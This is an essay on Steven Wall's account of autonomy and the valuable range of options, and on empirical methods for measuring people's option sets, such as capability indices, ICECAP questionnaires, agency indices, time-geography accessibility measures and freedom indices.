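In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall accepts that more options aren't always better but argues that an "adequate" range is too low a target. He gives three objections to Raz's test. An Old Order Amish community seems to pass it, although Wall doubts that it offers enough choice for autonomy. The test also covers drives that all humans share but may neglect what a particular person needs. And even if someone already has an adequate range, a further option that engages their interest could make their life more autonomous. Wall therefore asks which range of options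 would be best for a person's autonomy over a lifetime.

The value of a range of options depends on their number and variety, and also on whether they are worthwhile and whether the person sees them that way. The widest range therefore isn't necessarily the best. Wall includes options that involve giving up later ones, such as marriage, so even someone who starts with a very wide range may later have only an adequate one. He also argues that some enticing options draw people away from their own plans, as the sirens' song would have done to Ulysses. Wall adds that an unjustified threat can spoil the options it leaves open, especially when it comes from someone important in the person's life. If Mira keeps her job because of her employer's threat, the job itself may become worse for her.

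Past commitments matter too. Wall describes a man who has built his life around a family farm and loses it because of market competition. Even if five new jobs were open to him, he might no longer be able to live on his own terms. Wall calls options like the farm *vital*, because the person needs them to continue the life he has chosen. Under a rule that maximised the number of options, exchanging the farm for five jobs would count as a clear improvement. Wall doesn't conclude that everyone has a right to keep vital options, since the burden on other people may be too great. He argues only that a society that refuses to accept that burden shouldn't pretend the farmer still has all the options he needs.

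Wall's account seems to me the best description of what a person has reason to want, but it would be a dangerous target for an official. Wall offers no formula and says that finding the best range over a lifetime would take almost godlike knowledge. An official who tried to maximise the quality of Mira's options would have to decide which ones entice her away from her real plans, and could remove nursing on the grounds that she would regret it. Raz's test requires less knowledge and gives officials less excuse to take options away. An official could use it to set a minimum and let Mira decide which of her remaining options to give up.

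## Measuring option sets in real populations

An official who wanted to guarantee everyone an adequate range of options would first have to find out what options people have. Most records show only what people did, and people with very different options can do the same thing.

### What choices can't show

Suppose 90 of 100 factory workers stay in their jobs and 10 train as nurses. The employment records would be the same whether all 100 could have trained and 90 preferred the factory, or all 100 wanted to be nurses and only 10 could get places.

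*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that economists can't infer people's preferences from their choices alone when they don't know what each person could choose from. The most common solution is to assume that everyone had the same known list of options, which doesn't help when the list is what we want to measure. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) says that, in the worst case, choices depend entirely on which options people had and reveal nothing about their preferences.

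Repeated choices contain more information than single ones. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) estimate hidden option sets and preferences together from records of households' purchases over time. The method works if there are few possible sets or the records are long enough. In data on breakfast cereal, they found that ignoring the hidden sets can give misleading estimates of preferences. Households buy cereal every few weeks, but most people choose a career only once or twice, so records of career choices may be too short for this method.

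Another method is to pool the choices of similar people. *Applying the Capability Approach to Develop Multidimensional Indexes for Individual Opportunity Sets* (Gotoh, 2018) estimates a person's options from what people with the same resources and abilities, but different values, chose. If one of Mira's colleagues took a job in the next town and another trained as a nurse, Mira could probably have done either. The method is less helpful for determining whether she could report the machinery. If none of her colleagues has ever reported it, they may all have received the same threat, or they may never have wanted to.

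Silva-Leander wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet measured a capability set, more than three decades after Sen proposed the idea. He doubts that better techniques alone would solve the problem. To work out which options people passed up, researchers have to assume that people behave predictably, but Sen thinks people can set new goals and act on them. For example, researchers couldn't tell from the food in a woman's larder that she was about to begin a religious fast.

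### Achievements as a stand-in

Researchers usually compromise by measuring what people achieve and treating it as evidence of what they could do. The United Nations' Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, covers health, education and income. Statisticians convert each to a score between 0 and 1, then take the cube root of the product. A country with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0.70. A country with scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 has the same arithmetic average but gets only 0.46, because one very low score greatly reduces the product.

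The index can't distinguish a free choice from a restricted one. In one of Foster's examples, Jill becomes a teacher after her society, which considers engineering unsuitable for women, has removed it from her options. Her income and schooling would count the same if she had chosen teaching from a full range of careers. The index is somewhat related to influence and foresight, because health and money help people bring about the futures they want and education helps them foresee more of them. But it doesn't measure punishment or the number of options.

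Some economists use statistical models to infer capabilities from achievements. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* treats capability as a hidden quantity that researchers can estimate from both its effects and its causes. For example, a child who reads poorly but lives near a good school would get a higher estimate than her reading alone would suggest. In *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, Krishnakumar and Ballon applied this approach to Bolivian children's knowledge and living conditions, allowing each to affect the other. The result is a score for each area of life rather than a list of options, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about how capability turns into achievement. *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models* describes a way to test those assumptions by simulating people with different capability sets, recording what they do, and running the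 model on the records.

Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, followed elderly people in Japan, who sometimes go out and sometimes stay at home, to estimate the value of the options they didn't take. If a woman's welfare is 7 when she goes out and 4 when she stays in, the gap of 3 measures what they call her "unfreedom", because she does well only if she goes out. Comparing each person with herself removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as wealth, but not of things that change from day to day. If she goes out mainly when her knees don't hurt, the gap is partly due to knee pain. Someone who is equally miserable indoors and outdoors has a gap of 0, so they also estimate the size of the option set.

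In earlier work on a city near Tokyo, Kambayashi, Gotoh and colleagues (2024) found impaired capabilities even among elderly people without serious health problems, and greater impairment among disabled people and people who needed care (*An Application of Capability Approach to Data about Going-Out/Staying-Home Activities (2)*).

### Asking people what they could do

A more direct method is to ask people about their options. In 2009, the economist Paul Anand and colleagues published a survey with dozens of questions based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities. One question was how safe people felt walking alone near their homes. Answers about many areas of life were related to how satisfied people were with their lives overall.

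Health economists use a shorter set of questionnaires called ICECAP. The adult version covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. People choose one of four levels for each, from no capability to full capability, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Researchers convert these into scores between 0 and 1 using weights from a separate survey, in which members of the public pick the best and worst thing about each combination of levels they are shown.

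The weights may come from a different population than the one being studied. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a national study in China, used British weights because there were no Chinese ones. The British public's answers therefore determined how many points a Chinese father lost for lacking autonomy. The Chinese version of the questionnaire also replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness".

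Someone other than the agent may also answer the questions. In *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life*, staff in England filled in the version for older people on behalf of residents. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life* notes that the questionnaire wasn't designed to be answered on someone's behalf, although earlier research had provisionally recommended asking professional staff rather than relatives. One of its five questions is about the resident's control over their life, and a carer who decides when residents may go out isn't an impartial judge of that.

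Researchers usually test these questionnaires by comparing them with other measures. *Capability versus health* compares the version for older people with a standard health questionnaire among Chinese patients with a bone and joint disease. If capability scores simply followed health, the questionnaire would add little. In *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units*, Saly, Simon and colleagues (2025) assessed a version for people near the end of life, using patients in Austria. Such comparisons can't show whether a score reflects the size of someone's option set, because nobody has a true figure for that size.

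ICECAP largely doesn't measure the size of a person's option set. A woman with one excellent way to live can score 1, the same as a woman with twenty. Foresight affects the answers only indirectly, since people can't take into account options they have never heard of. Threats lower the score only if they make someone feel less secure or independent.

Beadle, Kansiime and Jantsch (2026), in *Operationalizing Sen’s capability approach using Bayesian item response theory*, used questions about perceived opportunities in four countries in Southeast Europe. They estimated a hidden level of capability for each person in several areas of life instead of adding up the answers. Models of this kind account for some questions being harder to answer positively than others, and they show how uncertain each estimate is. Kosovo had the highest overall capability but did comparatively poorly on the environment.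 Moldova had a low overall level but did better in the social dimension.

### When people get used to having little

Many international surveys use a single question about how free people feel. The World Values Survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. The World Happiness Report uses a Gallup poll question that asks whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with "your freedom to choose what you do with your life" (Patil and Rovenskaya 2024, *Agency for Sustainable Development*). A country's score is the share who are satisfied.

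A single rating may reflect both influence and fear of punishment, but we can't tell how much each contributed. It also doesn't measure the size of the option set, since Berlin's contented slave could truthfully say he was satisfied despite having few options.

Researchers can correct for participants' different standards by asking them to rate imaginary people as well as themselves. In a study published in 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese participants rated themselves higher on average. Participants also rated several imaginary people, including one with no say at all. When the researchers compared participants' self-ratings with their ratings of these characters, the Mexicans had more say.

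This correction assumes that people judge themselves and the characters by the same standard. It would fail for a woman who thinks a stranger who can't leave her village has no freedom, but considers it normal that she can't leave her own. Her answer to a more concrete question, such as whether she would need permission to visit a clinic, would depend less on what she considers normal. It still wouldn't reveal options she has never considered.

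### Asking why people act as they do

In 2007, Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire proposed a short list of questions about agency that surveys in many countries could use. Some are about who usually makes a household decision, and whether the respondent could make her own decision if she wanted to. The second part helps distinguish a woman who leaves the family budget to her husband by choice from one whose husband would stop her from changing it.

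Their list includes the Relative Autonomy Index, which covers punishment more directly than the other measures here. For a given activity, people rate from 1 to 4 how far they act because someone would otherwise punish or force them, because they want other people's approval, and because they value the activity themselves. In a common version,

score = 3 × own values − approval − 2 × fear.

Scores run from −9 to 9, and anyone who gives all three reasons the same rating gets 0. Suppose Mira keeps quiet about the machinery mainly because she fears eviction, and she rates her own values 1, approval 2 and fear 4. Her score is 3 − 2 − 8 = −7. A colleague who thinks that reporting would be wrong might give ratings of 4, 1 and 1, for a score of 9.

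The index depends on people's reasons for what they do, so it doesn't show what else they could do. For example, the colleague would still score 9 if she had no way to report, and Mira would still score −7 if the employer were bluffing.

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index combines questions like these with others about property, income, workload and group membership. The 2019 version for development projects has 12 equally weighted indicators, and a woman counts as empowered if she reaches the required level on at least nine. It can therefore classify a woman who acts out of fear as empowered if she reaches that level on enough of the other indicators.

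*Measurement properties of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2019) examined some of the index's questions using data from Bangladesh and Burkina Faso. Where possible, it tested whether the questions worked the same way in both countries. If they don't, women with equal agency may tend to answer differently depending on their country, and comparing the countries' averages is misleading.

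People may also hide threats from an interviewer, especially if the person who made them is listening. A private questionnaire can help, as can a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to anything directly. Half the participants see three harmless statements and report only how many are true. The other half see the same three and a fourth, such as "someone has threatened me to keep me quiet". If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% of people have received such a threat. The method doesn't identify who was threatened, so it can correct a figure for a population but not Mira's score.

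### Places within reach

Researchers in time geography calculate where someone could go, given where she has to be and when, rather than asking her how free she is. The Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand set out the approach in 1970. Kwan (2000), in *Evaluating Gender Differences in Individual Accessibility*, illustrates it with a mother who leaves work at 5 p.m., needs to buy groceries, and has to collect her daughter from a childcare centre by 6. If she can't visit any food shop on the way without being late, she has no access to one, however many there are near her home.

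Kwan's *Space-Time and Integral Measures of Individual Accessibility* (1998) compared twelve measures based on time geography, which account for limits on a person's time, with eighteen conventional measures. Conventional measures count the opportunities near a fixed point such as a person's home, often giving less weight to those further away. The study used travel diaries from Columbus, Ohio, and data on 10,727 plots of land. The two types of measure reflected different aspects of people's access, and those based on time geography were better at detecting differences between individuals, including differences between men and women.

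The later study shows what can go wrong without those limits. Kwan used GPS records from 89 drivers in and around Lexington, Kentucky, to count the businesses within a quarter of a mile of their routes over six days.

| | No children under 16 | Children under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,366 | 2,377 |
| Women | 2,273 | 2,774 |

Women with children under 16 in the household had the highest average, although the difference between the two groups of women wasn't statistically significant. Kwan warns that this doesn't necessarily mean these women had better access, because the data didn't show how much time they had or which activities they couldn't move.

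A simplified example shows how adding time limits can reverse the order. Suppose two groups of women work at the same place on a long, straight road with one shop for every minute of driving. The mothers leave at 5 p.m. and must reach a nursery 40 minutes away by 6. The women without children also leave at 5, live 20 minutes away in the same direction, and must be home by 7. Stopping at a shop takes 10 minutes.

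The mothers have 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 minutes to spare. They could drive up to 5 minutes past the nursery and back, or 5 minutes in the wrong direction from work and back, so they can choose from shops along 50 minutes of road. The other women have 120 − 20 − 10 = 90 minutes to spare, so they could drive up to 45 minutes beyond either end of their route and back, and can choose from shops along 110 minutes of road.

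| | Mothers | Women without children |
|---|---|---|
| Shops they drive past | 40 | 20 |
| Shops they could stop at | 50 | 110 |

The mothers have twice as many options by the first method and fewer than half as many by the second. The second is closer to what we want to measure, because a long drive the mothers can't avoid raises their count under the first.

Liao, Gil and colleagues (2025), in *Space-time accessibility supports participation in after-work leisure activities*, made a similar calculation for 2,415 working people in the Paris region. Their map had about 67,000 leisure places, such as bars and parks. They counted a place as reachable if

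(home to work) + (work to the place) + (the place to home) ≤ 90 minutes,

using each person's main form of transport and assuming that they left work at 5 p.m. By this test, 60.3% of people couldn't reach any leisure places at all.

That figure overstates how restricted people are. Anyone who commutes for more than 45 minutes each way has used up the 90 minutes before making any detour, but could still walk into the bar next to the office. Participants travelled for an average of 96 minutes a day, so 90 minutes is a typical amount of travel rather than a limit on what people can do.

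Liao and colleagues gave everyone the same 90-minute budget because basing it on how much each person travelled would have made the measure depend partly on the behaviour they wanted to explain. But a single parent then gets as much time as someone who lives alone, which removes one of the differences Kwan's approach can detect. They did find that caring responsibilities reduced leisure directly.

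People who could reach more places took part in more leisure, measured by time spent and the number of different places visited. The estimated effect was modest (coefficient 0.14). Liao and colleagues also report that most people chose places within their calculated sets, which supports the method, but this check can't apply to anyone whose set was empty.

Time geography measures physical influence well and gives the set a definite size. The basic version doesn't include foresight, though Kwan describes an extension that accounts for what people know about their city. *Space-time accessibility measures* (Kim and Kwan, 2003) also considers how long someone could stay at each place. None of these calculations includes punishment, so a woman whose husband would beat her for going to a café has the same score as her neighbour who faces no such threat.

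### What governments allow

Country indices come closer to measuring punishment, at least by the state. Patil and Rovenskaya list several, including the Human Freedom Index, the World Press Freedom Index and *Freedom in the World*. For *Freedom in the World*, analysts at Freedom House score 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 100. They consider what happens in practice as well as what the law says.

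These indices give everyone in a country the same score. Mira and her employer would get the same score, although he can threaten her home and she can't threaten his. A law that protects workers who report hazards might raise the score even if Mira had never heard of it. The indices also provide little information about the resources people need to use their rights, or about how many futures each person can bring about.

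Experts can have different standards too. V-Dem, a research project on democracy, therefore has several experts answer most of its judgement-based questions about each country. Its statistical model adjusts for how strict they are, partly by comparing their ratings of imaginary countries.

Patil and Rovenskaya reviewed these and other indices for the United Nations and concluded that none covers agency fully. By agency they mean the process of making choices and acting on them, not the size of an option set. They propose measuring four kinds of agency: primary (meeting basic needs), economic, socio-political, and sustainable (the ability to improve the lives of others, including future generations). As a very rough proxy for sustainable agency, they suggest 1 divided by the product of a country's carbon intensity and its GDP. That product is the country's total emissions, so if a country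 split in two, both halves would score higher even though nobody's life had changed.

### Weights and double counting

Anyone who combines several scores has to decide how much each one matters. Patil and Rovenskaya recommend against a single total, but they tentatively suggest that the area of a spider diagram, with one spoke for each kind of agency, could provide one. With four spokes, the area is half of (a + c)(b + d), where a, b, c and d are the scores in order around the diagram, so the total depends on how the spokes are arranged. If a country scores 4 on two kinds of agency and 1 on the other two, the area is 12.5 when the high scores are next to each other and 8 when they are opposite.

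Combining people into groups requires similar decisions. Gotoh and Kambayashi tried several rules, including a utilitarian one and a Rawlsian one, which gives priority to the worst-off, and the ranking of groups varied significantly with the rule. Suppose two people in one group score 9 and 3, and two in another both score 5. The utilitarian rule ranks the first group higher because its average is 6 rather than 5, but the Rawlsian rule ranks it lower because its worst-off member scores only 3.

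The simplest safeguard is to recalculate the results with other reasonable weights and report only the rankings that stay the same. Kosovo, for instance, might no longer rank first if the environment had a much larger weight.

An index that scores press freedom and freedom of expression separately may count the same act of censorship twice, giving it more weight than intended. Beadle and colleagues reduce double counting by modelling how the answers to different questions are related.

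Lists of options can also contain duplicates. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, argue that an option adds nothing to a capability set if another option is at least as good in every respect. Someone who can walk to work gains no freedom from also being able to hop there on one leg. Under this rule, a bar in the Paris data would no longer count if an otherwise identical bar were nearer.

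Most people in the hospital survey would disagree with the rule, because they thought even a terrible option added freedom. The rule also requires a full description of each option. If the data contain only prices and travel times, a bar where someone's friends meet may look like a worse version of the bar next door.
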